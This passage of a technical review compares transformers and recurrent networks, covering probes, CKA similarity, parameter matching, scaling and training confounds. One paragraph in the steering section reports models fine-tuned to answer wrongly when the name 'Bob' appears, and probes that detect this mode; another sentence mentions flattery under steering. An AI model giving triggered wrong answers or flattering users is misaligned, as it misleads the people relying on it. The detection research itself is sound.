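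The forum study of seven domains suggests another reason why a probe might favour transformers. Its author started from the hypothesis that the residual stream contains a feature if, and only if, the network needs it to predict the next symbol. The author published predictions for two of the domains before training the networks. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents researchers from fitting a hypothesis to the results and then presenting it as a prediction.

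The first of these domains was a set of paths through 8-by-8 mazes. Continuing a path requires information about the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. The author therefore predicted that training would raise the accuracy of a probe for the starting cell by no more than 0.10. The accuracy was 0.05 on an untrained transformer and 0.20 on a trained one, so the prediction failed.

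The author then proposed that attention copies symbols forward from earlier positions even when the network doesn't need them. If so, a probe should be able to read an unneeded feature when a single input symbol gives it directly, but not when the network would have to compute it from many symbols. The author tested this on a second domain, logs from a NASA web server. Training improved a probe for the size category of the first request by 0.17, as predicted. But it also improved a probe for the running count of large responses, which no single symbol gives, by 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position. The author had again predicted at most 0.10.

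Because the author made the predictions in advance, these failures are good evidence against the original hypothesis, at least for small transformers. The evidence for copying is much weaker. The study is small and informal, an AI system wrote much of the code, and the author gave the copying hypothesis only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test. The maze result may instead arise just because training makes the current cell easier to read, since the current cell gives some indication of where a path began.

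If attention does copy inputs forward, a probe might find more information in a transformer than in an LSTM because the transformer has kept old inputs, not because it represents the world better. The study did not include recurrent networks, which may also retain useless inputs when their state has spare capacity. Probing both families for features that aren't needed for any prediction would show whether they differ in this respect.

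### Similarity between networks that have not learned the task

Similarity scores such as CKA need no labels, so they avoid the choice between "black" and "mine". But a high score does not always mean that two networks have learned the same thing. With few inputs and many dimensions, CKA is high even for noise, because all the inputs are about equally far apart in both networks. For two networks of width d whose activations are independent noise, the CKA on n inputs is about

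d / (d + n)

With a width of 128, this gives a score of 0.56 for 100 inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. The grid walks have only a few hundred combinations of position and time, so noise spread evenly over 64 dimensions in one network and 128 in the other would score 0.2 to 0.3. The transformers and recurrent networks scored 0.5 to 0.7 against each other on two of the three kinds of walk, well above this level.

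*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a benchmark from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, compares transformers, LSTMs and GRUs. All the networks have two layers and similar capacity. The five tasks cover modular arithmetic, formal languages and associative recall, and the scores are averages over eight random seeds. The benchmark also compares networks that differ only in their seed, which gives a realistic upper reference point for similarity between architectures.

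The recurrent networks were more similar to each other than to the transformers. The difference was largest on strings of two kinds of nested brackets, where a normalised similarity index was 0.90 between LSTMs and GRUs and 0.55 to 0.68 between either of them and the transformers. However, the recurrent networks also performed much better than the transformers under the benchmark's single training protocol. A network that has learned a task should differ from one that has not, so the gap in similarity may reflect training success as much as architecture.

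The benchmark also showed moderate CKA between architectures when all the networks performed near chance. Networks that have not learned the task can still arrange the inputs similarly, such as by last symbol or length. A CKA of 0.6 between a transformer and an LSTM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well each performs and how similar untrained or unsuccessful networks would be.

Usama and Chang found the same problem in large language models. The average CKA between their models was 0.897 on questions that most models got wrong and 0.830 on questions that most got right. Only mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Pairs of models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Much of the similarity between models of related design can therefore exist before training.

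### Steering and lenses on recurrent models

Researchers used transformers to develop many of their methods for looking inside language models. If these methods worked badly on recurrent models, those models could seem less structured than they are. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent designs, and found that they mostly worked without major changes.

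Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vector is the average difference between activations on examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, hardly changed in either model.

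Paulo and colleagues also steered models through the recurrent state, which has no direct equivalent in a transformer. When they changed RWKV's state once, just before it answered, the model told a story in French instead of English. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering the residual stream alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, which makes sense because changes in the residual stream also enter the state.

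The tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the input words, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode words and to predict them.

The last experiment used models that Paulo and colleagues had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted linear probes on easy questions with the name "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, a standard linear probe scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer at recovering the correct answer. Detecting that the model was in its "Bob" mode worked slightly better in the transformer.

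These results make it unlikely that standard probes are heavily biased against modern recurrent models, but they may not apply to LSTMs, which Paulo and colleagues did not test. The tuned lens depends on a residual stream between layers, which Mamba and RWKV have but a standard LSTM does not. Paulo and colleagues also left out methods that trace a computation through individual components. That kind of analysis would show whether a recurrent network updates an Othello board with one rule or many.

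## Matching parameters, computation, memory and loss

Any comparison between a transformer and a recurrent network also depends on the sizes of the two networks. Researchers who say they matched two networks for size usually mean the number of parameters, but size can also mean how much arithmetic a network does for each symbol or how much it can store about the sequence. The two architectures use their parameters so differently that matching them on one of these measures usually leaves them unequal on the others.

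### Counting weights

An LSTM layer computes four vectors of length h at each step, one for each of the three gates and one for the candidate. Each vector depends on the layer's input, which has length d, and on the previous hidden state, which has length h. This takes h(d + h) weights per vector, so the whole layer has about

4h(d + h)

weights. A GRU layer computes three such vectors and has about 3h(d + h).

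In a transformer layer of width d, the attention block has four d × d matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. The MLP block usually expands the vector to 4d numbers and then shrinks it back to d, which takes another 8d² weights. The layer therefore has about 12d² weights in total.

At width 256, an LSTM layer has about 0.52 million weights and a transformer layer about 0.79 million. A transformer with the same width and depth as an LSTM therefore has about 1.5 times as many weights.

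Making the LSTM deeper or wider can correct this. Six LSTM layers of width 256 have the same number of weights as four transformer layers of that width, about 3.15 million. Four LSTM layers of width 314 have almost the same number. These two LSTMs may learn differently, so researchers who match parameters still have to choose between adding layers and widening them.

Parameter counts also differ in whether they include the table that turns symbols into vectors. In the recall experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a table of 128-number vectors for 522 symbols has about 67,000 weights, roughly a tenth of each network.

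### Memory, operations and steps

A one-layer LSTM of width 256 carries 512 numbers from step to step, 256 in the hidden state and 256 in the cell, however long the sequence is. A four-layer transformer of the same width adds 2,048 numbers to its memory for each symbol it reads, because every layer stores a key and a value. The table compares that transformer with a six-layer LSTM with the same number of weights.

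| | Six-layer LSTM | Four-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3.15 million | 3.15 million |
| Numbers stored after 20 symbols | 3,072 | 40,960 |
| Numbers stored after 1,000 symbols | 3,072 | 2,048,000 |
| Operations for the 20th symbol | 6.3 million | 6.4 million |
| Operations for the 1,000th symbol | 6.3 million | 10.4 million |
| Layer updates in a row to read 1,000 symbols | 1,005 | 4 |

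Both networks use each weight for one multiplication and one addition per symbol. Attention also compares the current query with the keys of all n positions so far and adds up their values, which takes about 4nd more operations in each layer of width d. This equals the work done with the weights when n is 6d, or 1,536 symbols at width 256. Networks with equal parameters therefore do almost the same amount of arithmetic on the short sequences in most experiments on world representations, but the transformer does more on long texts.

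The LSTM has to process the symbols in order, but its layers can overlap, with the second layer working on one symbol while the first works on the next. Six layers therefore need 1,005 sequential updates for 1,000 symbols. A transformer can process all positions in a given sequence at once, so it usually trains faster on modern chips, even if both networks do the same number of operations. When they generate text, both have to produce one symbol at a time.

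Matching the memory of an LSTM and a transformer is usually impractical. A four-layer LSTM would need a width of 5,120 to store 40,960 numbers. Each layer after the first would then have about 210 million weights, compared with 0.79 million in a transformer layer. Limiting how far back the transformer can attend would reduce its memory instead, but to store as little as the six-layer LSTM, it could keep only one or two symbols, which would give attention almost no context to use.

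Newer recurrent networks that store a matrix are easier to match to transformers. A 256 by 256 matrix holds 65,536 numbers, as many as one transformer layer of width 256 stores for 128 symbols, and the network needs few extra weights to update it.

### Recounting the wind tunnel models

The weight formulas are also useful for checking published comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues report the depth, width and number of parameters of the networks in their wind tunnel experiments. For all but one of the transformers and LSTMs they describe in full, the formulas give a parameter count within about 1% of the reported one.

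| Network | Layers | Width | Weights by the formula | Reported parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer for the mapping task | 6 | 192 | 2.65 million | 2.67 million |
| Transformer for hidden Markov models | 9 | 256 | 7.08 million | 2.68 million |
| LSTM for either task | 9 | 256 | 4.72 million | 4.77 million |

The transformer for hidden Markov models should have about 2.6 times as many parameters as the paper reports, so either the count or the description of the network must be wrong. The reported number would fit six layers of width 192, as in the mapping task. The July 2026 follow-up by Dalal and colleagues lists an eight-layer transformer of width 512 with 25 million parameters, which agrees with the formula. But the follow-up describes the release of the wind tunnel code as a future plan, so outsiders could not check the earlier network.

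The discrepancy changes which network is larger. The LSTM has 1.8 times as many parameters as the transformer by the reported counts, but the transformer has 1.5 times as many as the LSTM by the formula. It also affects whether the MLP that Agarwal and colleagues call "capacity-matched" is a match. Its 2.70 million parameters are close to the reported 2.68 million but only 38% of the 7.08 million given by the formula.

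The comparison with the LSTM used a different transformer, with a reported 2.7 million parameters. The paper calls this transformer smaller, which fits a count of 7.08 million for the nine-layer network better than a count of 2.68 million. If 2.7 million is right, the LSTM was larger than the transformer that outperformed it. In any case, a lack of parameters is unlikely to explain why the LSTM failed to track hidden Markov models, because Mamba did well with 3.77 million.

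### What each kind of matching answers

There is no single correct way to match two architectures. Each kind of matching answers a different question and leaves other things unequal.

| What is equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Which architecture makes better use of a given number of weights? | Memory, computation on long sequences, training time |
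| Computation | Which does better on a given budget of operations? | Number of weights, amount of training data |
| Memory | Does one do better only because it stores more of the past? | Number of weights, computation |
| Data | Which learns more from the same sequences? | Computation, training time |
| Loss | Do networks that predict equally well represent the world differently? | Size, and how hard each was to train |

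Agarwal and colleagues matched parameters in their recall experiment. All three networks had between 570,000 and 660,000 parameters and a width of 128, but after 137 symbols, each transformer layer stores 137 times as many numbers as an LSTM layer. This comparison shows how well each architecture uses its weights for recall, but not how well it uses its memory.

The choice of which quantity to match can decide which network does better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary transformers with transformers that apply the same layer several times. The networks that reused layers did slightly better at equal numbers of parameters and slightly worse at equal computation. Reusing a layer saves parameters but not computation. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every time step, but a transformer also reuses its weights at every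 position, so this kind of reuse doesn't save either family parameters relative to the other.

Matching transformers and recurrent networks by loss is the most direct way to compare their world representations, because it separates how a network represents the world from how well it predicts.

### Comparing networks at equal loss

Suppose the encoding fit depends only on a network's loss, not its architecture, and is 0.9 when the loss is 0.01 bits above the optimum and 0.7 when it is 0.05 bits above. If a transformer reaches 0.01 bits and an LSTM of the same size reaches only 0.05, the transformer will have the higher fit. An LSTM trained to the same loss as the transformer would have the same fit, so the gap would not show that the transformer's representations are more structured.

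This concern is realistic, because probe error on Mess3 fell together with the loss for most of training in Farrugia-Roberts's experiments. It makes the grid walks especially useful. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* calculates each network's loss exactly, by weighting every possible sequence by its probability. On Walker L, every network's loss is so close to the optimum that poor performance on the task can hardly explain the recurrent networks' lower encoding fits.

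Networks with equal loss may still have learned different things. According to the paper, this calculation does not measure generalisation. The longest inputs used for a prediction have seven moves, and there are only 16,384 of these, so some of the larger networks could partly memorise them. Testing on sequences left out of training would show whether the two families still match.

Two networks can also have the same average loss when one predicts early symbols better and the other predicts late symbols better. Their representations would then differ partly because the networks are good at different parts of the task. Matching the loss at each position avoids this.

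Selecting networks for equal loss can also hide how difficult they were to train. If we compared only the best recall runs from Lee and colleagues, we would see what a trained LSTM can look like, but not that LSTMs seldom learn the task. The successful runs may also be unusual in other ways.

Making the better network worse to match losses also causes problems. Stopping a transformer early to match an LSTM's loss means comparing a partly trained network with a fully trained one. In the five-process experiment with randomly replaced symbols, for example, a transformer stopped early would look more compact than a fully trained one. Using a smaller transformer avoids this, but a narrow network may have to compress its representation because it has too few dimensions.

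The best approach is to report every run's results and then compare the runs with equal loss. The full results show how easily each architecture learns, and the equal-loss comparison shows whether successful networks differ in their internal representations.

### Reading curves over a range of sizes

Training each architecture at several sizes can show whether a gap shrinks, grows or reverses with size, which a comparison at one size cannot. Dalal and colleagues did this for the transformers that had to recognise rotations. The table gives the error in bits with ordinary numbers and with new random labels in every sequence.

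| Parameters | Ordinary numbers | New labels in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 25 million | 0.008 | 1.20 |
| 152 million | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 316 million | Not reported | 1.17 |

With ordinary numbers, making the network nine times larger cut the error by a factor of 15, so testing only the smallest network would have greatly underestimated what transformers can do on this task. With new labels, enlarging the network hardly changed the error, so a lack of parameters probably doesn't explain the failure.

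A flat curve does not prove that the architecture is incapable, because every network on it may share the same training problem. Each point also depends on how well its runs trained. In a separate, longer experiment with ordinary numbers, a network with 25 million parameters still had an error of 0.097 bits after 436,000 steps, about 12 times the error in the table. Several runs at each size would show how much of a curve's shape is due to chance.

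One can compare two architectures' curves at equal size or at equal fit. Suppose a transformer has an encoding fit of 0.7 with half a million weights and 0.8 with two million, while an LSTM has 0.6 and 0.7 at the same sizes. At equal size, the transformer leads by 0.1. At an equal fit of 0.7, the LSTM needs four times as many weights. If the LSTM's curve keeps rising, the two networks differ in efficiency. If it levels off at 0.7 while its loss approaches the optimum, they more likely differ in how they represent the world.

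Replotting the same results with loss on the horizontal axis helps explain why the representations differ. If the two curves now coincide, the networks' representations differed only because one network predicted better. If the curves still differ at the same loss, the architecture probably affects the representation itself.

The grid walks already provide much of the data for such a graph, because both families were trained at several sizes and the gap in encoding fit on Walker L appears at every size. But each design was run only once, so small changes along the curve could be noise.

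### Scaling on natural text

Language models provide much longer curves, but researchers usually measure only their loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers on web text, using contexts of 1,024 tokens and leaving embeddings out of the parameter counts. The transformers did better, and their advantage grew with size. LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context about as well as transformers did. But their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions improved throughout.

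This helped establish transformers as the standard choice for large language models. But it is weak evidence about sequences of eight moves, which are too short for an LSTM to reach the point where it stopped improving on text.

Modern recurrent networks scale much better than older ones. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares xLSTMs, a modern recurrent design, with transformers across 672 training runs, using 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, a family of open language models. At every computing budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

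Many scaling studies estimate training computation as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This estimate omits the computation needed to compare queries with keys. For a transformer of width 768 that reads 8,192 tokens, the omitted computation is about 89% as large as the computation done with the weights, according to the formulas above. Beck and colleagues therefore counted all the operations in each architecture.

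To find the best size for a budget, they trained several networks on that budget, giving the smaller ones more data. Very small networks had too few parameters, while very large ones saw too little text. Beck and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size. They also fitted the loss over all sizes and amounts of data as

loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where E is the part of the loss that neither more parameters nor more data can remove, and the other constants describe how quickly the rest falls.

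The best xLSTM for a given computation budget had more parameters than the best transformer but used a similar amount of data. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for the best networks at each budget, both architectures fell close to a single line, so networks of equal size predicted about equally well. The xLSTM's advantage came mostly from using less computation to combine symbols, which left room for more layers or greater width. It therefore has a clear advantage when the networks are matched by computation, but almost none when they are matched by parameters.

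The result also depends on the length of the context. As the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given amount of computation became much smaller, because attention used more of that computation. The best size for xLSTM changed only slightly. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, xLSTM took 30% to 50% less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size. After that, the largest xLSTM produced each new token faster than the smallest transformer, because it did not have to read a growing store of keys and values.

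The comparison calls for some caution because several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and the researchers trained both architectures with a recipe they had developed for xLSTM. They also compared only loss and speed, so a transformer could still be better at particular tasks, such as recalling a detail from a long text.

These results also don't carry over to the LSTMs used in most experiments on world representations. The xLSTM in this study stores a matrix and updates it linearly, with gates that don't depend on its previous hidden state. This lets it train in parallel, but it probably also gives it Mamba's difficulty with tracking five objects. A classical LSTM doesn't have this difficulty.

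## Training procedure and data as alternative explanations

Even when two networks have the same number of parameters, one may do worse only because the training suited it less well. Suppose an LSTM fails at a task that a transformer learns. The failure reflects a limit on what the LSTM architecture can represent only if no choice of weights would solve the task. Such weights may exist, but gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, may rarely find them. Or gradient descent may usually find them, but this run had a bad learning rate or stopped too early.

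### Three kinds of failure

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No weights solve the task | A proof | One set of weights that works, whether trained or set by hand |
| Training rarely finds the weights | Failure across many settings and seeds, although a solution exists | Regular success with ordinary tuning |
| This run missed them | Success with another seed, another learning rate or longer training | Failure across a wide search |

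The hand-built LSTM for associative recall, which has one memory cell per cue, is evidence against the first claim even though no training run produced it. The LSTMs that Lee and colleagues trained support the second claim, because a few runs succeeded and most did not.

A researcher who knows a solution can also start training from it. If the loss stays low, the solution is stable, and the difficulty is in reaching it from random weights. If the loss rises, the learning rate may be too high. Arda and colleagues similarly closed most of the gap between transformers and Mamba-2 by changing how they initialised each model, so most of it came from learning rather than from what the models could represent.

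It also helps to compare the loss on training sequences with the loss on new ones. If both are high, the network did not fit its examples. If only the second is high, it learned a solution that fits the examples but does not generalise, and more data might help. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports such a case. On rearrangements of three objects, a transformer fitted the training sequences but failed on held-out ones, while two kinds of recurrent network generalised to sequences of 1,000 symbols. All the models had the same curriculum and grid of settings.

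Transformers and recurrent networks both learned to predict the grid walks almost perfectly. A recurrent network could in principle store the walker's position linearly, so the curved shapes in its hidden states probably result from how it was trained. A different training procedure might produce a different representation.

### Gradients that shrink or grow

To learn from a distant symbol, a recurrent network needs to know how a change in an early hidden state would affect a later loss L. The chain rule gives this as a product with one factor per step:

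∂L/∂h₀ = ∂L/∂h_T × J_T × … × J₂ × J₁

Here Jₜ is the derivative of hₜ with respect to hₜ₋₁. If every factor shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, then after 100 steps it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size. If every factor multiplies it by 1.1 instead, it grows by a factor of about 14,000. Researchers call these vanishing and exploding gradients. When gradients vanish, the weight updates depend mostly on nearby symbols, and the network learns very little from distant ones.

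Gradient clipping keeps an exploding gradient from ruining the weights in one huge step, but it does not help when gradients vanish. If the gradient has length 50 and the limit is 1, the algorithm divides it by 50, which keeps its direction.

The gates in an LSTM help keep gradients from vanishing. Along the direct path from the old memory cell to the new one, the derivative equals the forget gate's value. At a value of 0.99, 37% of the gradient survives 100 steps, but at 0.5 almost none does, so it helps to start training with the forget gates close to 1. In a transformer, attention connects any two positions in one step, so the gradient's path does not get longer with distance.

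Gradients also pass down through the layers. In a plain stack of LSTMs, a signal from one layer's cell to the next passes through an output gate and an input gate. If both gates start near 0.5, each crossing multiplies the gradient by about 0.25, not counting the effect of the weights. The nine-layer LSTM that failed on hidden Markov models has eight such crossings, which would leave about 0.00002 of the gradient. Residual connections avoid this by adding each layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct path. Adam, a common optimiser, partly compensates for small gradients by rescaling the update for each weight, but this does not restore the balance between near and distant symbols.

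Extra layers may not help an LSTM even when each layer connects directly to the output. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) added the outputs of all layers together to make training easier. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to predict, so lower is better. On Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, LSTMs with 10 million parameters had a perplexity of 69.1 with one layer and 74.3 with four. The deeper networks were also narrower, so problems with gradients may not be the only cause.

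Vanishing gradients are a poor explanation for the results on the grid walks, because the networks read at most eight moves, and a gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step still keeps 48% of its size after seven steps. Vanishing gradients could matter much more for recall from a list of over 100 symbols.

### One learning rate for two families

The learning rate sets the size of each step in gradient descent. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so the effect of a small change in those weights can build up over a sequence. A learning rate that is safe for a transformer may therefore be too high for a recurrent network. A lower rate may leave either network undertrained when the number of training steps is fixed.

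*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) measured this sensitivity in more than 3,000 runs on two tasks, recall with many probes and copying a sequence. On recall, transformers did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, a related model based on long convolutions, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow window. The grid of rates in *Zoology* could miss that window. With a finer grid, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width, although earlier work had suggested it could not.

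The number of layers can have a similar effect. A one-layer transformer did no better than chance on the recall task, while a well-tuned one-layer Mamba could solve it. A two-layer transformer solved it in every setting.

Tuning the learning rate can also change how important a component seems. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, added a short convolution, which mixes each symbol with the few before it, to small recurrent models. With one shared learning rate, the convolution raised the recall accuracy of a Gated DeltaNet from 0.52 to 0.98. When they tuned the learning rate for each version, accuracy was 0.87 without the convolution and above 0.99 with it, so the gain fell from 0.47 to 0.13. But tuning hardly helped a version of Mamba-2 without the convolution, which reached only 0.17.

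A shared training procedure can also disadvantage transformers. In *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, LSTMs and GRUs clearly beat the transformers under a single protocol, but a protocol tuned for transformers might give a different result.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* trained its recurrent networks with the same optimiser and schedule as its transformers, with a peak learning rate of 0.0001. This did not visibly hurt the recurrent networks' predictions on Walker L, which were slightly better than the transformers'. But training at two different learning rates can lead to the same loss and different representations, and nobody has checked whether another learning rate would change the encoding fits.

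### Rankings that changed with training

Melis and colleagues showed how much tuning can affect comparisons between recurrent networks. By 2017, researchers had reported that several new designs outperformed the LSTM on standard language benchmarks. Melis and colleagues retrained the LSTM and two of these designs, the recurrent highway network and a cell found by an automated search. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the amount of regularisation and a few other settings for each. The table gives the perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters.

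| Network | Best earlier result | Result after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM rose from last place to first. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned them well. In the same year, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-trained standard LSTM beat more complex cells.

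The effort was considerable. The tuner needed about 1,500 runs for one four-layer LSTM. Trying every combination of five values for each of its six settings would take 5⁶, or 15,625 runs. (The paper's figure of nearly 8,000 is 6⁵.)

A later study, *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023), found a similar effect when comparing transformers with state-space models. It used Long Range Arena, a benchmark in which networks classify sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 symbols. Researchers usually trained networks on it from random weights, and transformers did badly. Amos and colleagues first trained each network to fill in hidden symbols in the same training sequences, without using the labels or any other data. The table gives the average accuracy.

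| Network | From random weights | After pretraining on the task data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

The gap fell from 11.8 points to 0.5. Pretraining takes extra computation, but the gains remained large when Amos and colleagues gave both procedures the same amount.

Pretraining also reduced the need for a careful design. S4 has a special initialisation that makes the influence of old symbols fade slowly. When trained from random weights, a much simpler linear recurrent network with a diagonal matrix averaged 77% on four of the tasks, compared with 83% for S4. After pretraining, the simpler network averaged 83.4% and S4 84.5%. So a recurrent network's difficulty with distant symbols can come from its initial weights rather than from how it updates its state.

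However, pretraining did not close every gap. Amos and colleagues also trained networks to recognise spoken words, including versions that could use only earlier parts of the recording, as a GPT-2-style transformer does. Among these versions, S4 scored 9.1 points higher than the transformer before pretraining and 9.0 points higher after it.

The result probably applies less to most experiments on world representations, because their networks already learn by predicting symbols. It is more relevant to tests that train a network only on labelled examples, such as the rearrangement tasks.

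Newer work changes the order of the training examples instead. Boesch and Wee gave small recurrent models four pairs, then a long stretch of distractors, then a probe. One model scored 0.021, about the same as guessing. When training started with the probe close to the pairs and gradually moved it away, the same model scored 1.000. The limit therefore came from the training, not the size of the model's state.

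On longer sequences, success depended on when this curriculum increased the distance. With 512 symbols, training failed with all six random seeds when the distance increased on a fixed schedule, but succeeded with all six when it increased only after the model became accurate. Transformers can need this kind of curriculum too, as *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports for recall from lists of up to 4,096 pairs.

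### How much data, and which sequences

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many training sequences each architecture needs. In one task, the network adds numbers from 0 to 4 modulo 5, so the count returns to 0 after 4. Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five seeds each) solved new sequences. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one wide layer, which gives them the same number of weights by the standard formulas.

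The answer depended on what the network had to output. The table is for sequences of 2 to 20 numbers.

| Training target | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| The running total at each number | 2 million sequences | 80 sequences |
| All the running totals, written out after the sequence | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Only the final total | Not learned | Not learned |

The first format suits a network that updates a state at every step. In the second, the transformer can look back at the input and the totals it has already written, while the LSTM must store the whole input in its state before it starts to write. A researcher who trained both networks on 10,000 sequences would conclude that LSTMs are better at this task if they used the first format, and that transformers are better if they used the second. With 5 million sequences, both networks would succeed in both formats.

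Neither network learned the task from final totals alone, even with up to 16 million sequences. A linear recurrent network with a full, input-dependent matrix learned it from the same supervision with only about 1,100 sequences for lengths up to 30, so the data contained enough information to learn the task.

The ranking of two networks could also reverse as the amount of training data grows. Suppose network A has an error of 0.04 + 20/N after training on N sequences, and network B has an error of 200/N. With 1,000 sequences, A's error is 0.06 and B's is 0.20. With 10,000, A's error is 0.042 and B's is 0.02. This can happen when A's design helps it learn a roughly correct rule quickly but prevents it from learning the exact one. Ebrahimi and colleagues recorded only the point at which each network succeeded, so their results show gaps closing but cannot show whether a ranking reversed.

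They also tested whether learning one sequence length helps with others. They added up the data that separate networks needed to learn one length each, then divided the total by the data that one network needed to learn all the lengths. A ratio above 1 means that the lengths share a solution. The LSTM's ratio was well above 1 when it gave running totals at each step. The transformer's ratio was about 1 or less in every format, and 0.28 when it wrote the totals afterwards. In that format, one transformer needed 3.6 times as much data to learn all the lengths as the separate transformers needed combined.

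This may be relevant to the inductive bias probe on the line, where the walks have 1 to 100 moves. A transformer that learns a separate solution for each length could easily represent the same position differently in short and long walks.

The range of states a network reaches during training also matters. A recurrent network normally starts each training sequence from the same initial state, so it may never reach some of the states that occur in longer sequences. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) tested whether this explains why existing Mamba-2 language models fail on long text. After only 100 more training steps that started from more varied states, the models could handle sequences of 32,000 symbols, so their failure was mostly due to gaps in their training.

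What transformers learn also depends on their training data. Chan and colleagues trained transformers that learned in context only when the data had both repeated characters within a sequence and many different characters. In some runs, the ability appeared and then weakened as the network memorised more labels, so the result depended on when training stopped.

Data is plentiful in the grid-walk experiments. Each transformer trained on about 179 million walks, so each of the 16,384 possible sequences of seven moves appeared about 11,000 times on average. The test covers the same sequences. These experiments show what transformers and recurrent networks learn after seeing every sequence many times, but not which would represent the grid better after seeing only a small fraction of the sequences.

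How the data encode each change can matter too. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) studies networks that repeat the same computation several times before they answer. Repetition helped them track state in longer sequences, but only with suitable position information and a suitable encoding of each operation. They did best when each operation had its own symbol.

Changing the sequence length can also accidentally change the amount of training. A recording of 64,000 readings makes 4,000 segments of 16 readings but 500 segments of 128. With the same batch size, one pass through the longer segments gives an eighth as many weight updates. *The Von-Neumann State-Space Transformer for neural decoding* (2026) avoids this by making more passes when the segments are longer.

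### What a fair search needs

A fair comparison gives each architecture the same number of tuning runs and uses the best settings found for each. The range of settings searched has to be wide enough for both architectures. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range, the search should continue beyond it.

Equal tuning budgets may still not be enough if one family learns only within a narrow range of learning rates. Chan and colleagues drew 15 learning rates at random between 0.00001 and 0.1 for each architecture and depth. If a recurrent network learns only within a range whose upper end is twice its lower end, the chance that at least one of 15 draws falls in that range is about 69%, and that run would also need a suitable warm-up period. A grid where each rate is ten times the last, as in the experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, has only about a 30% chance of including a rate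 in such a range. A second, finer search around the most promising rates would help.

The search should choose settings by prediction loss on held-out data, not by the encoding fit or any other measure of structure. Otherwise researchers could tune one family until it gives the result they expect.

The best-scoring settings then need new runs with new seeds, because the best of many runs owes part of its score to luck. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models, the original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the new average. Changing only the seed typically moved perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5, and they concluded that only gaps of about 1.0 or more were reliable.

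A mean with a standard deviation is misleading when some runs learn the task and others fail completely. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, three seeds of one attention model scored 97.34%, 0.05% and 99.33% with one learning-rate schedule. Their mean is 66%, but no seed scored close to that. With a different schedule, all three scored above 99.5%.

Boesch and Wee therefore report how many seeds succeeded. On the task with distractors, 1 in 10 succeeded without the curriculum and 7 in 10 with it. If a network succeeds in one run out of ten, three seeds will all fail 73% of the time, and 29 seeds are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. The nine-layer LSTM failed five times in a row, which would happen about 5% of the time even if its true success rate were 45%.

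Measures of representation, such as the encoding fits on the grid walks, also need to be repeated with several seeds and learning rates for each design.
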